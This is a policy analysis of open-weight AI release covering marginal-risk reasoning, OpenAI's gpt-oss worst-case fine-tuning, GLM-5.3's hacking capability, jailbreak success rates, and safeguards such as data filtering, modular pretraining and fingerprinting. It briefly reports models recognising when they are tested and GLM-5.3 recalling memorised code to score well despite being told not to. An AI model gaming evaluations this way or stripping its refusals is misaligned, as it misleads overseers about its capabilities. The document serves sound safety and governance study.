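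They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. On their own, the studies did not show that open models had increased the danger, though their conclusions may still be correct.

The conclusion about software flaws is out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had used an open model to find flaws automatically. Two years later Z.AI's partners used GLM-5.3 to find more than 2,000, and anyone can now download that model. The framework allows for such changes, since assessors are meant to repeat the exercise as models and defences change. But it can't settle whether a developer should publish, because it includes no method for weighing the added harm against the benefits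 of release. It also covers only dangers that people have already identified.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain crime, and 2% of them succeed with the tools they have, which makes 20 crimes. If a developer then publishes a model that raises the success rate to 3%, there are 30 crimes, so the release adds 10.

If a comparable model were already online and had raised the rate to 2.8%, there would be 28 crimes without the new release, so the release would add only 2. The new model is equally capable in both cases, but the baseline, the situation the assessor compares it with, has changed.

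The rate could also climb from 2% to 3% through five releases that each add 0.2 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 2 crimes to the 20 or more that would happen anyway. Together the five releases add 10 crimes, the same as the single large one, even though none of them looked dangerous on its own.

The example assumes that the number of people attempting crimes and the strength of defenses stay fixed, but in practice both would change. An easier tool may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If 500 more people try, a 3% success rate among all 1,500 gives 45 crimes, so the release adds 25. Defenders may also use the new model. If they fix enough weaknesses to lower the success rate to 1.8% among the original 1,000, there are 18 crimes, fewer than before the release. Much of the dispute about hacking is over which of these effects is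 larger, and a test of the model alone can't measure either.

### Why the parties choose different baselines

People who favour release usually compare a new model with everything already available, including search engines and earlier open models. If criminals can already do nearly as much without the new model, they argue, blocking its release takes it away from honest users and protects almost nobody. People who want legal limits or proof of safety worry that five small increases in danger can add up to a large one, so they prefer to compare each model with a fixed level of danger or with the level before the first release.

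Both baselines are reasonable, but they suit different decisions. A developer controls only its own release, so it can fairly ask what that release changes. A government sets a rule for every developer in its territory, so it should count the harm that all their releases add together. That total excludes releases from abroad, so if three of the five developers in the example work in other countries, a national rule prevents at most 4 of the 10 added crimes.

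An open model can add a lot of harm if closed services of equal ability refuse to help with attacks, but it adds much less if criminals can easily trick those services. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe and want assessors to examine how well its safeguards work. Some hackers also use a black market to buy jailbreak prompts, stolen keys to commercial services and models built for crime. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said that attackers could now download GLM-5.2 and make their own versions of such tools. By his account, the release saves criminals money and trouble, which adds some harm, but less than giving them an ability they could not buy.

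Tse and colleagues accept comparison with existing models as a way to decide how much testing a release needs, but they think a comparison made on the day of release does not settle how much harm the model will do later. Using DeepSeek-R1 as their example, they argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards. They add that the strongest models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the release-day test results may also be wrong.

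### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most detailed published attempt to measure marginal risk before a release, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, the company's staff played the role of an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of a few million dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch. They retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models using OpenAI's own training methods.

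They first made a version that almost never refused a harmful request and was otherwise about as capable as before. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

The biology tests covered planning, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test, researchers with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used and that nobody could find online, then added errors for the models to diagnose. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's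 model with a browser. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests at least one other open model scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

Training gpt-oss in hacking raised its scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system might alert its owner.

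They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI also applied an absolute limit. Its framework rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found the retrained model below "High" in both biology and hacking.

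OpenAI's choice of baselines affected the result in two directions. For biology, it compared gpt-oss with a special version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a criminal might get by tricking the public version. Few criminals would get that much out of the public version, so this comparison makes gpt-oss look safer. But OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open models for harm, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it probably was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, along with small training sets, simple tools and noisy scores. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real task.

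The company was judging its own product, and outsiders can check its method but not the retrained models, which it kept private for good reason. The result was plausible for a model of that strength in 2025, but it is weak evidence about models released since. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out, and they expected that even small open models might reach that level.

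### GLM-5.3 and software attacks

GLM-5.3 is the open model with the strongest evidence of added risk so far. On 29 September 2026, a month after its weights appeared, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of whether the model could build working attacks by itself, comparing it mainly with Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results from two tests. In the first, the models had to turn a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a complete attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. The second had 100 tasks based on open-source programs, and success meant taking full control of how the program ran. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

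Anthropic treats that change from zero as crossing a threshold. Four tasks in a hundred is few, but GLM-5.2 is a fair baseline for marginal risk because it was the model an attacker could download two months earlier. A less formal trial is more worrying. One Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

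Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulations, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but can also help defenders. As a competitor, Anthropic had reason to emphasise the danger, but CAISI had separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model for cyber work.

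The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. The first closed model to complete such attacks was GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

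Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. When it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often recalled the original code from its training and could compare it with the altered version. Recalled code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for what the model had already found. The model repeatedly wrote out code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models use their memory in the same way, so this need not change the ranking, but it may make all of them look better at finding new flaws than they are. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of finding known vulnerabilities, so memory could also inflate Z.AI's own figure of 84.5% on that test. Memory can't explain the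 browser trial, since nobody had published those flaws.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have estimated how many months pass before an open model matches the best closed one. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

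AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on these tasks. AISI also ran a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it thinks would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in this result because it comes from fewer tests, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them.

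Open models were also cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model made less progress, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Assessments of added risk should therefore include price, particularly for crimes where one success in many attempts is enough.

The other estimates fall in a similar range. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was comparable to closed models from February at hacking and to those from the previous December in overall ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind, based on how long a person would need for the hacking tasks a model can complete. The length of task that the best models could complete had been doubling in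 about the same time, so open models could handle tasks roughly half as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Open models | What the testers measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
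| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | Length of hacking task | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, in Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap narrowed by July and widened by October. Epoch's figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview at building attacks, even though Mythos Preview did not exist six or seven months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks, so it may be stronger at them than an average over many tests suggests. An assessor worried about one kind of attack should look at the tests closest to it.

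The number of months by which open models trail closed ones also doesn't measure how much harm a release adds. For an attacker who can't use closed models, the relevant comparison is between the new open model and the previous one. People who favour release can argue from a short gap that keeping a model closed only briefly delays access to its abilities, while those who favour restriction can argue that each open release gives everyone abilities that closed developers were still restricting a few months earlier.

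### What defenders can do with a few months

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders warning. When a closed model gains a new attack capability, they can expect to face people using an open model with the same capability some months later, with no provider monitoring that use. AISI calls this interval preparation time, and Project Glasswing's partners used it to look for vulnerabilities.

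A few months is long enough to repair a web browser that updates itself, but short for a hospital or power company that has to test each change before installing it. Organisations that can use the closed model also benefit most from the time, while others have to wait for somebody else to find and fix the flaws in their software.

Even quick repairs can help attackers, because a fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's programmers had published in the browser's code but not yet sent to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that, for six releases of the browser, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who once had weeks to distribute a fix may now have to publish and deliver it at almost the same time, as Drupal's security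 team tries to do.

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict these abilities to well-meaning users. Restricting them may be impossible over a year or two, but a delay of a few months can still prevent some attacks.

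The delay is longer for people without expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home graphics processor match the best models within a year. Until then, an attacker has to rent or own larger machines.

### Harm on record

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of large-scale harm that open models have already added. Face-swapping programs existed before, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune an open image generator on a particular woman and share the result with others, who need no skill to use it. Many of these generators run on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues already cited several real incidents in early 2024, and Civitai's mass deletion in 2025 and the requests that reached AI Forensics' test apps in 2026 show how common such abuse has become since. This harm can be established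 without a capability test, but how much of it people would have caused with older tools or closed services remains unknown.

There is less evidence on hacking. The most serious case is the series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used an open DeepSeek model. The reports don't establish that the break-ins depended on the model's open release, since DeepSeek also sells access to its models and the attacker might have succeeded with a different model. To measure marginal risk, investigators would have to know what the attacker would have done without the weights, and they rarely can.

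One specialist told Axios in June 2026 that many of the AI-written attack programs seen in real use "just aren't that good right now", and that criminals' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. This assessment predates GLM-5.3 and may no longer hold, but it is a useful check on test results, because a model can succeed in a laboratory, with an expert setting it up, long before ordinary criminals get much from it.

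A shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, because their misuse is hard to detect. Companies with closed models monitor how customers use them and publish what they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* refers to one such report, which includes cases of misuse for surveillance and for developing conventional weapons. The developer of an open model can't monitor its use this way, and a victim who recovers a malicious program usually can't tell which model wrote it. Police and security companies could improve the evidence by recording which models they find on machines seized from attackers and what the attackers used those models for.

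### Harm inferred from tests

Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that tested whether language models help people find the information needed for a biological attack. Neither found a significant improvement over using the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. However, the strongest models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its closed products as "High" in biology.

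Recent tests suggest that open models are becoming more capable but have few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. Anthropic found that the open models it tested were behind the frontier on simulated intelligence and weapons work, but often at a level it still considers concerning.

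This evidence doesn't show how many people could use a model's answers to produce a pathogen. A study to measure this would have to give novices a model and a laboratory, compare them with novices who had only the internet, and stop well short of anything dangerous. Even a careful study would use substitute tasks and a few dozen or a few hundred people, almost none of whom would resemble members of a determined terrorist group.

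People who fear biological misuse reply that the size of the possible harm matters as much as the evidence for it. If a release raises one group's chance of killing ten million people from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds 10,000 expected deaths, even though the group would still fail 998 times in 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument can justify almost any restriction if people can invent the probabilities, and no existing test can distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. Developers and governments can reduce the guesswork by testing whether a model helps novices with the steps that stop most attackers, such as laboratory work that fails for reasons not covered in textbooks. Evidence that it does is a much stronger reason to withhold its weights than good answers to exam questions.

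## Can safeguards survive once weights are public?

If developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, they could publish very capable models without making the most dangerous abilities public, and release would conflict much less with safety. The risk zones that Tse and colleagues propose depend on whether safeguards survive modification, because a model is green only if its risk stays acceptable after other people have changed it.

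At present, people can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into open models. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in the weights. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so refusals still prevent some casual misuse. The report expresses more concern about highly motivated people.

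Researchers often measure tamper resistance in steps of hostile further training, each of which slightly adjusts the model's weights using a batch of examples. Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. People who design defences often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples, but when other researchers tested such defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Those that survived more training tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removing it more expensive.

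Unlearning, which means deleting a dangerous ability from a finished model, has not solved the problem. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing methods on public models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins such as geography facts and a programming language. No method met all three of their goals, which were to remove the chosen ability, withstand attempts to restore it and leave related skills intact. They concluded that unlearning can't yet support the safety case for an open model by itself.

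### Deep Ignorance

The leading defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the filtered models to know as little as possible about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

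Their filter had two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and passed any document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents with almost no computing power. A small model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, could then classify the rest by whether they were really about dangerous biology. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

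The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. Another version kept more harmless science by using both stages in the last part of training, when the text is more specialised.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version that scored each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

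The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not give them the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the defences that the researchers had added to finished models for comparison.

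However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. Adding a defence that disrupts how a model handles such text helped, but no combination they tried withstood both hostile training and supplied information.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model to repeat it. But a model could still explain the paper or combine it with others. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows no virology may also be worse at finding the right papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

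### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

The hostile training took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, a small amount of computing for anyone able to do such training at all. It used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand more.

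They think the real obstacle may be getting good data. The set they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect because it takes expertise. This is plausible for a lone novice, but a state laboratory may already have the experts, and one group that succeeded could share the retrained model with everyone else. Nobody has measured how much effort assembling such data would take, or how well the data would work.

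The models were also small and deliberately basic. They handled only text, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For the largest models, filtering meant that learning about medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power. The effect grew with training scale across the hundredfold range tested.

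Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI, by contrast, found its own version of filtering ineffective when it tested gpt-oss. Developers seldom say how much they filtered or how, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

Filtering training data seems to work best on a whole field of technical knowledge. A model can't work out the details of an unusual laboratory procedure from novels and recipes, so removing a small share of documents may keep it from learning them. Casper and colleagues found less success with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on specialised knowledge.

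Hacking knowledge is harder still to filter out, because a programmer who fixes a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker would use it, and ordinary code teaches much of the same skill. Casper and colleagues list how to separate attack from defence as an open question. Filtering therefore has the most support in biology, where defences take longest to build, and much less in computer security, where the strongest evidence of added risk comes from GLM-5.3.

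Labelling the data is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. A narrower definition of unwanted material would keep more harmless science but miss more dangerous text. Developers also have to filter text in many languages, as well as images and video, and they may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run. It is also unclear whether a large model could learn a dangerous ability by combining documents that each look harmless.

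Current practice is often more basic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters designed for particular harms to future work.

### Teaching safe behaviour from the start

Some researchers add training data as well as removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web pages that a program had scored for harmfulness. They rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added lessons about why some conduct is wrong. They also marked unsafe passages with a warning tag, which lets a program steer the model away from generating similar text.

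They tested the models after some harmless extra training in mathematics, which often weakens refusals. A model trained on ordinary data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Training only on the safest pages raised this to 43.8%, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognise a harmful request. The rate fell to 33.6% with rewritten pages, 25.1% with refusals and 20% with moral lessons. The full method, including the tags, reduced it to 8.4%.

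This is useful protection against accidents, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would survive an attack. Someone who runs the weights can leave out the steering program, and the extra training was not hostile. O'Brien and colleagues later tested filtered models from the same project against hostile training and found that they were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a general willingness to comply, which a model can easily relearn.

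*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic examples of good behaviour to the existing data improved a model's starting behaviour, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. A developer could do this and also filter dangerous biology out of the data.

### Withholding selected abilities

Filtering also affects legitimate users, because a model trained without virology data can't help a vaccine researcher. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to make such knowledge removable by adding a small module to the main network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared network. Deleting the module then removed much of the model's virology knowledge. A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted scientists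 and publish the weights without that module.

The researchers tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in a model with 800 million weights. A score of 0.6 on a removed subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model, trained on all the data, did after 60% of its training, so lower scores mean more effective removal. With complete labels, the modules worked about as well as filtering. When only half the data had labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on removed subjects and the filtered one 0.85, apparently because training on unlabelled virology papers still mainly changed the virology module.

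A score of 0.60 still looks high for a subject that was supposed to be removed from the model. In small models, much of it probably reflects general language skill, which helps on any subject. Scores on removed subjects fell as the researchers increased the model's size from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But their test of hostile training was mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

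Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation holds in the largest models or after the training that turns a model into an assistant. Modules also can't cleanly separate abilities that overlap, such as attacking and defending a network. Thinking Machines, which develops open models, says it is researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence.

### Tracing altered models

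Tracing could help investigators identify the model a harmful derivative came from, though it can't prevent misuse. It could also fill in some of what uploaders leave out about which earlier models a derivative was built from, and so recover licence terms that usually disappear within a few generations. A developer can hide an identifying mark, called a watermark, in the weights, or investigators can look for a fingerprint, which is a pattern the model already has.

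*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identified the origins of 76 derivative models with high accuracy by using the internal pattern associated with refusing a request. The pattern survived compression, fine-tuning and merging, but was vulnerable in models whose safety training had been deliberately broken, which are the ones investigators would most want to trace.

Methods that compare weights directly are typically poor at recognising models made by merging or distillation, according to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026). A distilled model may inherit none of the original's weights, but its writing may still identify it. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found detectable patterns in the text of distilled models, and could even distinguish lightly adapted versions of the same original.

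These tests cover few models compared with the three million on Hugging Face. *TokenPrint* (2026), another fingerprinting study, used a main pool of 32. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole platform with current methods would take millions of comparisons. At that scale, even a low rate of false matches would wrongly link many models, so a match is a better reason to investigate than to punish. Existing methods also can't yet determine how much each parent contributed to a merged model, and watermarks can vanish after ordinary changes such as compression.

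### What a regulator could require

A regulator could reasonably require developers of the most capable open models to disclose what they filtered from the training data, how much they removed and how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The documentation for six mentioned curating data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none of it mentioned training to resist tampering. Only the gpt-oss documentation included tests of a deliberately altered version. Developers may have done more than they reported, and a disclosure rule would reveal whether they had.

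A regulator could also require such tests before release, since several developers have now run them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss team, reports that versions of its model without refusals gave no useful help in its test cases on military and terrorist uses. The model may simply have known little about the subject, but the public is protected either way. There is no standard set of attacks yet, so passing may mean different things at different companies.

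It is also defensible to require developers of new models above a high capability threshold to filter a short list of biological subjects out of their training data. Filtering took little computing in *Deep Ignorance*, and the possible harm is very large. The regulator would have to announce the list before training began, because filtering a finished model's data would mean training it again. The regulator should also test the result, given OpenAI's failure with gpt-oss, and let vetted researchers use unfiltered models on controlled servers.

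Regulators could not reasonably require a safeguard that nobody can remove, since no developer has one. They could require safeguards to withstand a set number of training steps, but this could mislead people, since thousands of steps may cost an attacker very little. Watermarks that survive deliberate removal and removable modules in the largest models are still research goals.

Developers have limited reason to pursue these goals themselves, because the work is expensive and any safeguard it produces will be imperfect. Governments that want safer open models could pay for it. They could start by funding a test of filtering on a much larger model and independent attempts to break the resulting safeguard.

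## Should release be governed by fixed rules or revisable policies?

Sites that host other people's content often revise their rules. Hugging Face has changed its content policy several times and keeps some discretion to go beyond it. Its staff can also restore a model that was removed by mistake. Open-source programmers, by contrast, promise that a licence's terms will not change for people who already have the program, because few companies would build on code whose author could withdraw permission.

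Neither fixed rules nor revisable policies fit the decision to publish model weights. A government or developer can change its release policy every month, but each change affects only unpublished models. If officials allow a release in March and learn in June that it was a mistake, they can refuse the next model, but people will still have copies of the first. If they wrongly refuse a release in March, they can allow it in June, and users lose three months of access.

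### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets out in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a judge or official to decide afterwards what was allowed. For open weights, a rule might forbid publishing any model that scores above 60% on a named hacking test, and a standard might forbid publishing a model that is unreasonably dangerous.

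Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the effort and expense of the two. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to gather the information and settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to guess how an official will judge their conduct, and the official has to decide each case. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. However, a rule may fit badly, covering some harmless conduct and missing some that is harmful.

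These drawbacks suggest treating different models differently. People publish models by the million, so a clear rule that exempts almost all of them saves many people the trouble of asking. Only a few developers publish models near the frontier in any year, so officials can examine those models one at a time. A rule written in advance would probably miss whatever is new about them.

Standards are usually applied after the fact, which is a problem for open-weight releases. A court can decide after a crash whether a driver was careless, and the prospect of paying damages makes other drivers take care. A court that decides in 2028 that a 2026 release was careless can punish the developer, but it cannot retrieve the weights. An official would therefore have to apply the standard before publication. That amounts to licensing, which in the United States faces constitutional limits on official discretion.

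A rule doesn't have to be fixed, though people often treat the two as the same. Legislators can write a precise number into a law and let an agency change it every year. By contrast, courts have applied the duty of reasonable care for generations without changing its wording, even though what counts as reasonable has changed as new machines have appeared.

### Predictability against changing evidence

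Developers have the most to gain from fixed rules because they may commit to spending money on a training run many months before they can publish the result. If the requirements change in the meantime, a closed developer can add safeguards to its service and still sell access, but a developer that planned only to publish may be left with a model it cannot use. Companies that build on open models also want to know whether there will be a next version.

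Fixed rules also make it easier to treat people equally and to resist pressure. When Hugging Face removed one version of GLM-5.3 promoted for hacking and left similar ones online, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had a good reason. A published rule would have given the uploader a standard to cite in an appeal. An official who must apply a numerical threshold can refuse a minister or a lobbyist more easily than one who must use judgement. But lobbyists can still influence the people who set the threshold, so a fixed rule protects officials from pressure only between revisions.

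The case for revisable policies rests on how quickly the evidence has changed. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) was published in July 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, after a meeting of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Its 18 signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published an open model that it clearly should have kept closed, though they called this judgement tentative. A fixed rule based on the evidence of 2024 might have let Z.AI publish GLM-5.3 two years later without any test of its hacking ability.

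Fixed rules can also become too restrictive over time. If a government had banned the publication of language models as large as GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI was withholding it, the ban would now cover Ai2's biggest Olmicro model, which is tiny by current standards.

The two camps disagree most about what to do while evidence is thin. Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, since a model's danger may become clear only after someone has misused it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues instead that a risk estimate depends on how confident people are in it as well as on the probability and size of the harm, and that governments should not restrict a general-purpose technology on low-confidence evidence. Both arguments concern the consequences of acting before the facts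 are known, which a small calculation can make clearer.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is considering the next two six-month periods. The public gains 10 in each period in which it has the weights. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, in which case releasing it causes a single loss of 200. The expected loss is 10% of 200, or 20, so publishing now is worth 10 + 10 − 20 = 0.

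Suppose the developer instead spends the first period testing, and the tests reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The public gains nothing in that period. In the second, the developer publishes the model if it is safe, which has a 90% chance, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A permanent ban would be worth 0, the same as immediate release. In this case, the best policy lets the developer decide after learning more.

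With a 1% chance of danger, the expected loss from publishing now is 2. Publishing now is therefore worth 18 and waiting is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the delay leaves the public about 8 worse off. For any chance of danger p, publishing now is worth 20 − 200p and waiting is worth 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 5.3%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting and learning the truth |
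|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| About 5.3% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 18 | 9.9 |

Waiting is the better choice at 10% only because nobody can reverse the release. If the developer could recall every copy after one period and so avoid the loss, publishing at once would be worth 10 in the first period and 9 in the second, a total of 19. A company that offers a model through its own servers is closer to this position because it can switch the model off, though it may not notice the danger in time.

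The value of waiting also depends on what the developer learns. If it learns nothing, it faces the same 10% risk in the second period with only one period of benefits left, so publishing would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 and it should not publish. If the tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never fail a safe one, the developer publishes in 92% of cases, including 2% in which the model is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.2. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it would bring a benefit of 10 but an expected loss of about 10.5, so the developer should not publish and has gained nothing by waiting. A rule that requires a pause without requiring good tests may therefore only delay useful models.

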